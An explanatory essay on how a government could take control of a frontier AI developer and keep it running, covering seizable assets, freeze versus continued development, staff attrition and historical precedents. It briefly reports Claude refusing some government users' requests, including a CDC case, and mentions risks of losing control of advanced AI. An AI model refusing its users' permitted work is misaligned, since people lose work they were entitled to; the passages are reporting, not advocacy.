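# Keeping a frontier AI developer running after a state takes control of it

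## What a frontier AI developer is made of and how a state could take control of one

A frontier AI developer, or lab, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Everyone counts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as frontier developers, and most people include Elon Musk's xAI. Their models write software, find security flaws and help intelligence analysts, and governments have come to see them as strategic goods. That raises the possibility of a state takeover. A takeover is any arrangement in which a government, rather than the owners, has the final say over what the company does, even if the government doesn't buy or confiscate anything. As of December 2026, no government has seized a frontier developer.

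If a state took control of a frontier AI developer, the practical test would be operational continuity, meaning that the company's critical work continues without a damaging break during the transfer. A court order can transfer a building or a file to a new owner within a day, but not a research team.

### How the company works

Training data consists of text, code, images and a growing share of material that earlier models wrote. Engineers clean the data and feed it to a program on a training cluster, tens of thousands of specialized chips wired to work as one machine. Over weeks or months, the program adjusts a vast set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model predicts the data well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. A further stage, post-training, turns the raw model into one that follows instructions and declines certain requests.

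Serving the model to customers is a separate operation. Other clusters hold copies of the weights and answer requests around the clock, and staff maintain the software that handles accounts, screens for misuse and logs failures. Compute means the chips, data centers and power used for both jobs. Labs own some of it and rent much of the rest under long contracts from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft.

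Running a frontier AI developer depends partly on tacit knowledge, which is know-how that people use but have not written down, and often cannot. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard draws on a few years of technical work at one of these companies and describes researchers who choose settings for a training run without knowing whether they will work, sometimes get excellent results they can't explain, and have to analyze disappointing runs to learn what went wrong. Labs keep records of such experiments, but much of what the researchers know is never recorded. Someone who holds enough of this knowledge is a key person, whose departure would stop or greatly slow a critical task because nobody else could soon do it. Money doesn't reliably buy a replacement team. jhallard's example is Meta, which hired top researchers from its rivals with pay packages in the tens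 of millions of dollars and in early 2026 had still not rejoined the leading developers.

A frontier AI developer also depends on its customers, and not only for revenue. Their use of the product reveals preferences and unusual cases that go into training the next model, and investors are more willing to pay for the next cluster when revenue is growing. Most of a lab's daily work is software development, so a better coding model also speeds up work on its own successor. Anthropic told investors in its October 2026 prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly perform its research, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A government that seized the weights would therefore also get models that do some of the developer's coding and research.

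### What a state can seize, what it must rent and who can leave

| Part | Can a state take it? | The catch |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Yes | The model keeps the behavior that training gave it |
| Code and training data | Yes | Methods that suit one lab's systems may not suit another's |
| Experiment records | Yes | They mean most to the people who ran the experiments |
| The lab's own buildings, chips and power plants | Yes | The new operator has to know how to run them |
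| Compute in cloud companies' data centers | Only by renting it, or by taking over the cloud company as well | The contract may give the provider a way out |
| Future chips and electricity | Only by buying them, though a state can jump the queue | Chip orders take months or years |
| Staff | No | They can resign |
| Customers | No | Their revenue and usage data leave with them |
| Investors | No | They can decline to fund the next round |

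Cloud compute is the borderline case. A determined state could seize the data centers, but it would then be taking over a second business, one with many other customers. It would more likely keep paying rent. Much then depends on whether the lease has a change-of-control clause, which lets one side end or renegotiate the deal when the other side's owner or controller changes. Otherwise, physical assets can change hands fairly fast. jhallard thinks an existing data center could pass to a new operator within weeks, provided the operator can use it.

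The state has a much weaker hold over staff. Whether workers stay depends on their outside option, the best alternative they have if they leave. For a leading researcher, that is often a similar job at a rival lab nearby, and California does not enforce non-compete agreements. According to jhallard, a surprising share of the core researchers already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so they can also afford not to work. The government can make life difficult for employees on visas, but that is not enough to get good research out of them.

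### Forms of control, from weakest to strongest

Governments can get a lot from a lab without controlling it. Under an executive order that Trump signed in June 2026, developers may voluntarily give federal agencies access to advanced models 30 days before release. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, in The Cairo Review, describes the result as state access without formal state control.

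Compulsory orders are the mildest form of actual control. The main American instrument is the Defense Production Act of 1950, under which the government can place a priority-rated order, one that a supplier must fill ahead of its other customers' orders. A state can also prohibit things, as when a US export-control order temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026. Orders leave the shares, the management and the choice of what to build next in private hands. The lack of control over what is built next is the biggest gap, because jhallard calls a model obtained this way a depreciating asset that competitors will surpass within a quarter. Ordering a new model, retrained to the government's preferences, is difficult because officials can't specify the outcome of a training run the way they can specify a ventilator, and it isn't clear that existing law covers products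 that don't yet exist.

A government can also take shares in a developer or appoint directors to its board. Ordinary shares bring a portion of the profits and votes, while a golden share brings a veto over certain decisions, whatever the government paid for it. The board hires and fires the chief executive. The other owners keep their stakes, and the managers still run the company day to day. Under the definition above, controlling a majority of the board counts as a state takeover, but holding 5 or 10 percent of the shares does not. jhallard thinks a government might gain a majority in an ugly way, if official pressure lowers a lab's valuation until it needs a bailout and the government demands board seats in return.

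A state can go further by appointing an administrator, a person or agency that exercises the powers of the board and the managers. The owners lose their say in how the company is run but keep their shares, so they still have a financial interest in whatever it is worth when the administration ends. The United States did this in 2008 with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, under a law that Congress wrote for housing finance.

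Under full ownership the state holds all the company's shares or all its assets. The employees' labor, the rented compute, the suppliers and the customers stay in private hands because the company never owned them. As a government moves from issuing an order to outright ownership, it gains increasing authority over the resources in the top rows of the table but no additional authority over those in the bottom rows. It may well have less authority over the bottom rows if the stronger measure prompts people to leave.

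### The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War

The sharpest confrontation so far between the US government and an AI developer began as a dispute over contract terms. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That fall the department told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and permit all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop all but two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans, because it did not believe Claude was safe for either. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these facts as undisputed.

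On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department shut a supplier out of its systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats seem inconsistent, since one treats the company as a danger and the other treats it as indispensable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on February 26. The next day, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with the company, including business unrelated to the military, but did not invoke the Defense Production Act.

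Anthropic went to two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. One is a defense procurement law, 10 U.S.C. 3252, which was the subject of the July hearing that Parloff (2026) covered in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. The other is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, under which challenges go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8, that court declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case, as The Volokh Conspiracy reported in *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

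On August 27, District Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it, denied the company a fair process and gone beyond what the procurement law allowed. She noted that officials kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic right after banning it as a supposed saboteur, and added that the department was free to pick another vendor. On September 25, however, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority concluded that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulation.

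Both rulings can stand because they concern different statutes. Together they seem to let the department keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them, while blocking the wider boycott. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear its case. The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would grant it, because the full court had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

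In the litigation, Judge Lin found that Anthropic has no access to Claude once it is running in a national security system. The company can't see how the department uses the model and can't enforce its usage policy there by technical means. The D.C. Circuit majority stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. (One such case, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, involved the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it.) A copy of the weights therefore keeps working as its developer trained it to, even when the developer is locked out. A government that wanted different behavior would need people who know how to retrain the model.

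Anthropic's owners and managers stayed in charge of the company throughout. The government tried to stop doing business with it, which is nearly the opposite of taking it over.

### The argument over public ownership in 2026

The idea of the government taking equity in AI companies came up separately. On June 2 Senator Bernie Sanders announced a bill for a one-time tax of 50 percent on the stock of the largest AI firms, payable in shares to a public fund that would have voting rights and board seats. Three days later Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and make the public partners in AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had been privately pitching a government stake to officials well before that, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. By July Altman was proposing a 5 percent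 stake in each leading AI company, according to press reports that Moon (2026) summarized in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*.

Sanders's fund could plausibly end up with the final say over a lab, while Altman's would hold a small minority position. The administration already has positions of that kind elsewhere. Lichtenberg cites a Cato Institute estimate that it holds equity, warrants or golden shares in roughly 20 private companies. Trump has since said, in a TIME interview published on October 1, that he would not nationalize the frontier labs but might take shares in them, as the government did with the chipmaker Intel, where it owns 10 percent. Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, notes that Anthropic and the administration have both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

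Opinion on outright nationalization doesn't follow party lines neatly. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, warned in June that nationalization would speed up the merging of corporate and government power. *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (Thierer, 2026), from the R Street Institute, argues against any government control or ownership of AI. From the left, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) likens the technology to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, said he had been telling fellow executives for six months that the state would nationalize their companies.

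The Cairo Review's forecast is less dramatic and probably better. It says the United States is not close to formally nationalizing the labs, and expects them to stay privately owned but come to operate like regulated strategic infrastructure, with the government reserving seizure for a crisis. It lists events that could change this, such as a Chinese breakthrough or a training run that officials learn about too late.

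### A captured shell or a working company

People who have thought about what would follow a seizure tend to expect one of two outcomes. The first is that the state ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier. In what jhallard calls a thought experiment, a lab under compulsion slows down without anyone deciding to slow down, three or four senior researchers leave within a month, and investors and then customers lose confidence. The only step in the scenario with much of a precedent in 2026 is the first quarrel over contract terms.

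The opposing view is that states have taken over complicated organizations before and kept them running. The US government ran the country's railroads during the First World War and has managed defense contractors for decades. jhallard concedes much of this. A lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, but one where 15 executives oversee largely automated research would be much more like a defense contractor, and governments know how to deal with executives. Since every lab is trying to automate its research, a government that waited might eventually gain workable control of a company still at or near the frontier, but jhallard doubts that politicians will wait.

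## Choosing what to keep going: a freeze, the existing service or new models

A government that takes over a frontier developer has to decide what the company is for. It has to do this before it chooses managers or sets terms for staff, because the decision determines how many people, computers and customers it needs to keep. The decision also determines what counts as failure. A lab that falls behind the frontier has failed if the government wanted new models, but has done roughly what was intended if the government wanted to stop them.

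### Three possible goals

Under a custodial freeze, the state secures the models and stops training more capable ones. It may let a few users, such as intelligence agencies, keep running them, but it doesn't promise anyone a service. Under maintained service, the company keeps serving, patching and monitoring its existing models but doesn't train more capable ones. Under continued development, the company keeps training models that compete with the best in the world.

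No lab has yet pursued any of these goals under state control, so the comparison below rests on the nature of the work.

| | Custodial freeze | Maintained service | Continued development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that must go on | Guarding the weights, controlling access, preserving code and records | The same, plus answering requests, fixing faults and blocking misuse | The same, plus experiments, training runs and tests of new models |
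| Staff groups needed | Security, some infrastructure engineers, lawyers, a few people who know the models well | Also operations, customer support, misuse monitoring and a small post-training team | Also the core researchers, data teams and training-cluster engineers |
| Compute | Secure storage and a small test cluster | The serving clusters | Serving and training clusters, with more needed for each generation |
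| Money | Little or no revenue, while old leases still fall due | Revenue that shrinks as the model ages | More capital than revenue supplies, from investors or the treasury |
| How long the state can hold it | Indefinitely as pure custody, a few months if it wants to restart | Several months at near full value, longer for users who prize stability | As long as the staff are willing and the money lasts |

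A freeze that ends the public service would stop a developer's revenue but not cancel its compute commitments, which are large. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion and its compute commitments at $895 billion, with OpenAI at about $70 billion and $750 billion. Each company has therefore committed to spend around eleven times its annualized revenue on compute.

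Both a freeze and maintained service require a definition of "more capable". This is hard to define because engineers can improve a model without a big new training run, through further post-training, better tools or more time on each problem. Even a patch that fixes a coding fault makes the model slightly better at coding. Companies' own safety rules suggest one way to set a threshold. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that OpenAI's rules called for new safety tests at every doubling of effective compute, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. (Effective compute counts gains from better algorithms as well as raw computation.) A freeze order could forbid any increase of that size. It would also need a limit on measured abilities, since a limit on training wouldn't cover gains from tools.

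The state can choose different goals for different models. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release because of the model's hacking ability, but kept selling its other models. A government could similarly lock up one model, serve the rest and postpone the decision about training.

### How fast a frozen model loses value

A frozen model works as well as it did on the day of the freeze, but it loses value as other models improve, and it falls one day further behind the frontier every day. Data in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) illustrate this. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its weights. When Moonshot released it on November 4, 2026, it matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By December 3, the same weights were 93 days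 behind.

Past lags give a rough forecast of how soon others would match a leading lab's model if a state froze the lab. Closed rivals, which keep their weights private, catch up fastest. According to figures from the research group Epoch AI, reported by The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score on Epoch's index of general capability for about a year. Since February 2024 the lead has changed hands 17 times, and the median stay at the top has been about seven weeks. On that record, a lab frozen while in first place should expect a rival to pass it within about two months.

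Open-weight models take longer to catch up, and how much longer depends on the test. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best of them had been an average of four months behind the closed frontier since January. Raschka put Kimi three months behind in December, though the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Hacking ability seems to spread a little more slowly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a gap of 4 to 7 months in mid-2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a gap of 6 to 7 months.

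Tests that developers can't see in advance give longer lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own choice of tests suggested about two months. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and two of them were not public. *How far behind are open models?*, which compares 17 sets of tests, also found a longer lag on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months). Developers can tune a model to familiar tests, so the longer figures are probably a better guide to unfamiliar work. Three to eight months is a reasonable range for planning, but the actual lag could be shorter or longer. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models as a group have trailed American ones by 4 to 14 months since 2023, with an average of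 seven.

The lag also limits how long custody protects anyone. In September 2026, five months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete software exploits by itself at a comparable level. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) describes the case in a joint report on Chinese models and adds that a user can strip out such a model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of compute. Nobody can recall copies that have been downloaded, so once a downloadable model has the same dangerous skill, guarding the frozen weights does little to keep that skill from attackers.

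A freeze might slow the followers somewhat. The committee says that much of the apparent Chinese progress rests on outputs that developers took from American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. A custodial freeze would close off one lab as a source only if it also ended the public service, and the followers could still copy the other labs. Each lost month would also set the frozen lab back further than it used to, because progress has sped up. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two before.

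Commercial value can disappear even sooner. Vercel, which hosts web applications, found that models have a half-life of six weeks among its users and that most of its AI traffic goes to models less than two months old (Cawley, 2026, *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release them*). Vercel's customers are software teams, which can switch quickly. A bank or ministry that has to approve every model before use probably moves more slowly, and jhallard accepts that some military users care more about reliability than about having the latest model.

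Even those patient customers could switch to an open-weight model, which AISI points out gives users a stable base because the provider can't change or withdraw it. It may also be cheaper. One of AISI's long hacking exercises cost about $85 to run on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 on Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5 in the main exercise, although DeepSeek's model did less well. A state-run service with an aging model would have to compete with open-weight models of similar ability that cost less to run.

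### The argument over a freeze

The main reason to freeze a lab is the belief that its next model could do great harm. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) makes the broadest case for stopping. Barnett and Scher think the default course of development is likely to end in human extinction. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about advanced AI. Someone who shares even part of their fear would accept a lot of lost revenue to avoid the next training run.

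A freeze is also the easiest goal to carry out. Hastings-Woodhouse says that pausing a single training run is technically simple and that most of the delay comes from permissions. The state would need security staff and infrastructure engineers, whom it could recruit from many industries, and only a few people who know the models deeply.

In principle, a freeze also gives defenders more time. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as a preparation period, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix software before attackers get equivalent tools. This argument supports a freeze only if officials let defenders keep using the frozen model.

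Critics reply that rivals will carry on. Parekh scores Anthropic and OpenAI equally on model capability, so freezing either company would give the other the lead. Barnett and Scher propose a worldwide halt rather than a stop at one company, with governments monitoring and restricting the chips needed for frontier training. They acknowledge that even this would be hard to implement, would delay AI's benefits and would not be a complete strategy.

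Supporters of a freeze can answer that a government strong enough to seize one lab could order its domestic competitors to stop too. Such an order would cover OpenAI and Google but not Chinese labs such as Moonshot. If every American lab stopped and Chinese labs kept their present pace, the lags above suggest that the American lead would last between three and eight months. Those months could be worth having if the government had a plan for using them, such as negotiating an agreement with China or repairing critical software. Without such a plan, the case for a freeze is weak, unless the seized lab was so far ahead that no other lab was close to building equally dangerous models.

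The other objection is that researchers may leave. People who joined a lab to build new models have little reason to stay when it stops building them, and rivals will hire them. The freeze would then move skilled people from the lab the government controls to labs it doesn't. In jhallard's thought experiment, the first to leave are senior alignment researchers, who work on making models behave as intended, because the government has forced the lab to remove a model's refusals. But a freeze imposed for safety reasons might keep some of these people, especially if they could go on studying the existing models, while colleagues who care most about the next model left.

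How much the departures matter depends on whether and when the state wants to restart training. Barnett and Scher think that learning to proceed safely could take decades of research, and over such a long period losing today's training teams matters little. The loss matters much more to a government planning a six-month pause, because a research team relies on unwritten knowledge and habits of working together. Officials can't disperse a team and then rebuild it by hiring the same number of people.

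### The argument over continued development

If the government wants the lab to stay worth controlling, the lab has to keep training models. New models give researchers the work they came for and customers a reason to stay, and the lab gets to use them first. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product, Codex, as saying that early access to the company's Astra model raised his team's productivity so much that it brought some plans forward by six months. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. Under a freeze, the lab's remaining engineers would soon have worse tools than their competitors, as well as an older product.

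There is also a security argument for continuing research. jhallard thinks small advantages compound quickly in fields such as cyberwarfare, so a model a few months behind may be of limited use there. A government that seized a lab to get the best hacking or defensive tools would lose that advantage if it then stopped the research.

Of the three options, developing new models depends most on willing staff. Staff who do the minimum can sustain a freeze or the existing service, but they aren't enough for a lab that is trying to beat OpenAI or Google. In jhallard's scenario, the lab delivers the retrained model that the government demanded but takes twice as long as usual. Senior staff then leave, which forces managers to reorganize teams that had nothing to do with the government's project.

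The more basic objection from people who favor a freeze is that success would be dangerous. Barnett and Scher examine a US national project that races to build advanced AI. They rate the risk of misuse as low because one body would control access, but they see a high risk of losing control of the AI, of war between great powers, and of a harmful regime becoming permanent.

Hastings-Woodhouse partly answers this in her design for a government-run project. She argues that its leaders should keep the option of giving up the race if they can't make the technology safe. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run at once, and longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. To resume, the technical teams would present a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the risk is acceptable. She thinks a single national project would have an advantage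 over private companies because it could apply one set of stopping rules to all the work. Today a careful lab may weaken its rules because a careless competitor is catching up.

But that advantage depends on her assumption that the project is the only one in the country. A government that took over one lab would still have competitors at home as well as abroad. Officials would presumably have seized the lab to stay ahead, and would be reluctant to stop development when a rival had just released a better model. Stopping rules are still worth writing before the takeover, because continued development is the hardest goal to combine with caution.

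Keeping the existing service running avoids part of this dispute. It retains the revenue and the operations staff, and it doesn't require research breakthroughs. But it gives the core researchers as little to do as a freeze does, so a government that later wanted new models would have nearly as much trouble restarting development as it would after a freeze. It makes most sense as a temporary measure while officials decide.

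### A worked example: restarting after six months

A simple calculation shows why departures matter. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured how fast staff leave a frozen lab. Suppose a constant share *a* of the remaining key staff leaves each month and the lab hires no replacements. After *m* months, the share still there is (1 − *a*)^*m*. If 4 percent leave each month, 78 percent remain after a six-month freeze (0.96^6). If 12 percent leave each month, 46 percent remain (0.88^6). A lab that started with 200 key people would have 157 left at the lower rate and 93 at the higher one.

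The total delay from a freeze is its length plus the time it takes to rebuild the team. Suppose that once the freeze ends, the lab can restore 5 percent of the original team each month, net of further departures.

| Share leaving each month | Key staff left after six months | Time to rebuild | Lag on restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 78% | 4.3 months | 10.3 months |
| 12% | 46% | 10.7 months | 16.7 months |

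Either way, a lab that was level with the frontier when the freeze began would be further behind it than the best open-weight models are now, so its government would own weights less capable than ones it could download for free. A three-month freeze sets a lab back far less if few people leave. If 4 percent leave each month, 88 percent remain at the end of the freeze and the total lag is a little over five months, compared with more than nine months if 12 percent leave each month.

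The sum probably overstates the damage in some respects. A depleted team would still get some work done while it was being rebuilt, and could copy methods others published in the meantime. Followers sometimes catch up quickly. Open models caught up with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo only in July 2024, according to SemiAnalysis, but by that December DeepSeek V3 had matched the much stronger GPT-4o. The seized lab might also have had an unreleased model that put it months ahead on the day of the takeover.

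On the other hand, even a full team needs weeks or months to train and test its first new model, and the lag grows until that model is ready. Averages can also obscure gaps in particular skills. Suppose a task needs three specific people, each of whom decides independently whether to leave. The chance that all three are still there after six months is 48 percent at the lower departure rate and 10 percent at the higher one. In practice, colleagues often leave together, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI, so a lab could lose a whole specialty in a week.

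### Changing the goal later

Some of these choices are much easier for a state to reverse than others. Engineers can pause a training run, save its progress and resume it later, so a state that stops developing new models and only maintains the existing service loses little but time in the first few weeks. Switching off the public service is technically just as simple, but customers have to find another supplier at once, and many won't return.

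A freeze gets harder to reverse with time. To restart the service, the state needs operations staff, serving clusters and customers who trust that the service won't close again. To resume developing models, it also needs the research team. If the state has given up rented chips in the meantime, another company may be using them. If someone steals or publishes the weights, no later decision can restore control over them.

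When there is no immediate danger, it makes sense to start with the broader goal and narrow it later. The government could continue training under strict limits, or maintain the service for a fixed period while researchers work on security and on understanding the existing models. Choosing a freeze after that would lose some time, but a government that freezes first and then changes its mind will have lost staff. If officials have good reason to think a model is dangerous now, they should stop the run even if staff leave.

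The departure rate gives a rough deadline for the next decision. If 4 percent of key staff leave each month, half are gone after 17 months, but at 12 percent half are gone in less than five and a half months. Officials should count resignations from the first week rather than wait for a scheduled review.

Hastings-Woodhouse's rule about pauses would help because each extension would need approval from someone more senior, so a freeze couldn't continue by default. Her proposal for restarting is more demanding, since a supermajority of the board would have to approve each major stage of a new model's development, from the start of training to its first use inside the lab. That is a sensible precaution, but it makes the restart date uncertain, and researchers with offers from rivals may leave before the board votes. Before the freeze, the government would need to decide who can end it and what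 evidence they will require, and it would need to tell the staff on the day the freeze begins.

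## Choosing who runs the company under state control

Once a government has set the goal, it can leave the lab's managers in place and give them orders, appoint an administrator over them, hire a contractor to operate the lab, or run the lab from a government department. The choice matters most for continued development, which depends on people who make technical decisions that officials can't easily check, and least for a custodial freeze, which mostly needs guards and engineers.

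### Four management models

| Model | Who gives the orders | Who employs the staff | What tends to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing managers under government orders | Officials set limits and targets, and the managers decide the rest | The company | Managers who dislike the orders do the minimum |
| Administrator | The administrator, using the powers of the board and the chief executive | The company | The administrator depends on deputies who know the work |
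| Contractor | A government agency sets the program and budget, and the contractor decides how to do the work | The contractor | Hiring a contractor takes months, and the agency's controls multiply over the years |
| Government department | Officials, through their normal chain of command | The government | Hiring, purchasing and pay follow rules written for other kinds of work |

Under the first two models, employment contracts carry on unchanged, so work can continue without interruption and nobody has to sign anything. Under the other two, staff have to move to a new employer, which gives anyone already thinking of leaving an obvious moment to do so. A government in a hurry will therefore probably start with one of the first two, even if it eventually wants a contractor or a department to run the company.

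### Factories and coal mines in the 1940s

During the Second World War, the US government took over dozens of plants, mines and transport lines, usually to end or prevent a strike. In June 1941, for example, the Army seized North American Aviation's aircraft factory in Inglewood, California, where a strike had stopped production. Most of the workers came back within days. The company's own managers ran the factory under an Army officer's supervision, and the Army left in less than a month.

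The biggest peacetime case followed in May 1946, when President Truman seized the country's soft-coal mines during a national strike. The Interior Department appointed the mining companies' executives as operating managers for the government, so the same people stayed in charge. The Supreme Court later held that the miners had become government employees for the purposes of a dispute over a strike injunction. Output fell from about 578 million tons in 1945 to 534 million in 1946, when there was a long strike before the seizure and a shorter one during it. Output recovered to about 631 million tons in 1947, and the government returned the mines in the middle of that year.

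These takeovers worked partly because officials only had to settle the terms of employment and could leave the digging and riveting to people who already knew how to do it. The managers also had a reason to cooperate, since the strike had stopped their production and the government was restarting it.

### British Steel since April 2025

Britain's takeover of the British Steel works at Scunthorpe is more recent and much better documented. The site has the country's last two working blast furnaces. In March 2025 its Chinese owner, Jingye, turned down a £500 million government offer and announced plans to close the furnaces. Officials then learned that raw material orders were being canceled or diverted. A blast furnace that runs out of material and cools is expensive and difficult to restart, so the government had days to act.

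Parliament passed an emergency law on Saturday, April 12. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the government's intervention in British Steel's Scunthorpe site* (2026), officials and advisers from the accounting firm EY reached the site that evening, and Jingye's representatives lost access to the premises and the company's accounts. On April 14 British Steel named an interim chief executive, Allan Bell, and a chief commercial officer, Lisa Coulson. Both were long-serving employees, and the business secretary had approved them, according to City AM's *British Steel announces new interim leadership*.

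The arrangement combined the first two models in the table. Jingye kept its shares but lost any practical say, and insiders ran the company under fairly narrow government instructions. David Bickerton, the official responsible for the program, said in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) that the government had not taken control of the company and could only give orders to keep the furnaces running. By the end of January 2026 the government had issued 17 instructions, covering the furnaces, safety, the workforce and funding. But it was also paying the bills, which presumably gave officials more influence than the instructions did.

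The takeover kept British Steel running. On April 25, the company was one day away from its minimum stock of iron ore pellets, but a ship arrived on April 30 and supplies later stabilized. The permanent workforce grew from 3,683 to 4,052 by the end of January, and managers told the National Audit Office that some people who had left were coming back. But production fell short of the weekly plan almost every week, partly because old equipment kept failing.

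The takeover also left British Steel without some of the support it had relied on from its owner. Jingye had run the company closely and handled much of its business from China, and Bickerton told the Public Accounts Committee that this left gaps in what British Steel could do alone. At the start of state control, the company had 203 critical jobs to fill, including chief operating officer and human resources director. A state that took over Google DeepMind would face a similar problem, because the lab depends on its parent company for chips and data centers.

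Emergency control of British Steel lasted longer than ministers had planned. They meant to decide on the company's future ownership by the end of July 2025, but the government did not nationalize it until July 2026 (The Irish Times, *Britain nationalises British Steel in bid to safeguard domestic steelmaking*, 2026). By January 31, 2026, the intervention had cost £377 million, including £15 million for advisers. By June 18, the government had put £555 million into the company, some of which the company still held as cash, stock and unpaid customer bills.

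Public ownership brought a more conventional structure. Officials had told the committee that they wanted to set objectives and leave an experienced board to meet them. Alan Lovell became chair on September 14. He is a turnaround specialist who has been chief executive of six companies, including the construction group Costain (Salvador, 2026, *Alan Lovell takes over as British Steel chair as government pursues turnaround*). British Steel still lists Bell as interim chief executive. It also lists a chief restructuring officer, Kelly Jones, who previously ran a semiconductor company after the Ministry of Defence bought it.

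British Steel's board does not yet have a plan to work from. In September the Public Accounts Committee's *As British Steel costs top half a billion pounds, PAC asks govt* (2026) put the continuing cost at £1.3 million a day and found no credible plan for making the company financially sustainable. Within two days, the government had found people who could keep the furnaces hot, but more than a year later it still hadn't decided what they should turn the company into.

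A steelworks can survive that kind of indecision for a while because its product changes slowly. If a frontier lab went a year without a decision, the best downloadable models would have time to overtake every model it had when the state took control.

### Contractor-operated laboratories

Since 1943, the United States has designed its nuclear weapons in laboratories that the government owns and private or university contractors run. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone for six decades and is now part of the group that runs it. An AT&T subsidiary ran Sandia, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of the weapons, from 1949 to 1993, and a Honeywell subsidiary runs it today. The Department of Energy sets the program, pays the costs and grades the contractor's performance. The contractor employs the scientists and decides how they do the work.

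Scientists helped bring about this arrangement. The Army originally planned to make the Los Alamos researchers officers, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's first director, was willing to accept this. The physicists Robert Bacher and I. I. Rabi objected that research would suffer under military discipline. Oppenheimer needed people like them, so the Army dropped the plan and the scientists worked for the university.

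Los Alamos produced working bombs in a little over two years, and the weapons laboratories have maintained the stockpile without explosive tests since 1992. A research organization can also change operators and keep its team. When the Department of Energy brought in new contractors at Los Alamos in 2006 and 2018, most of the staff moved to the new employer and kept the same jobs. The 2018 change took about a year from the formal call for bids to the handover.

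In 2014 a panel set up by Congress and led by Norman Augustine and Richard Mies found that detailed government supervision had damaged trust between officials and the laboratories. Officials were checking compliance with rules when they should have been judging the quality of the work.

These weapons laboratories also differ greatly from a seized AI company. The government founded them and never had to win over the staff of a successful private business. Weapons designers who dislike a new operator have few other places to do the same work, while AI researchers can usually go to a competitor.

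The state would also have to choose a contractor. A rival lab would know the work but have a clear conflict of interest. A university or a defense company would be more neutral, but would have to learn the business from the people it was supposed to manage. The most workable contractor might be a new company formed by the lab's own staff, if they agreed.

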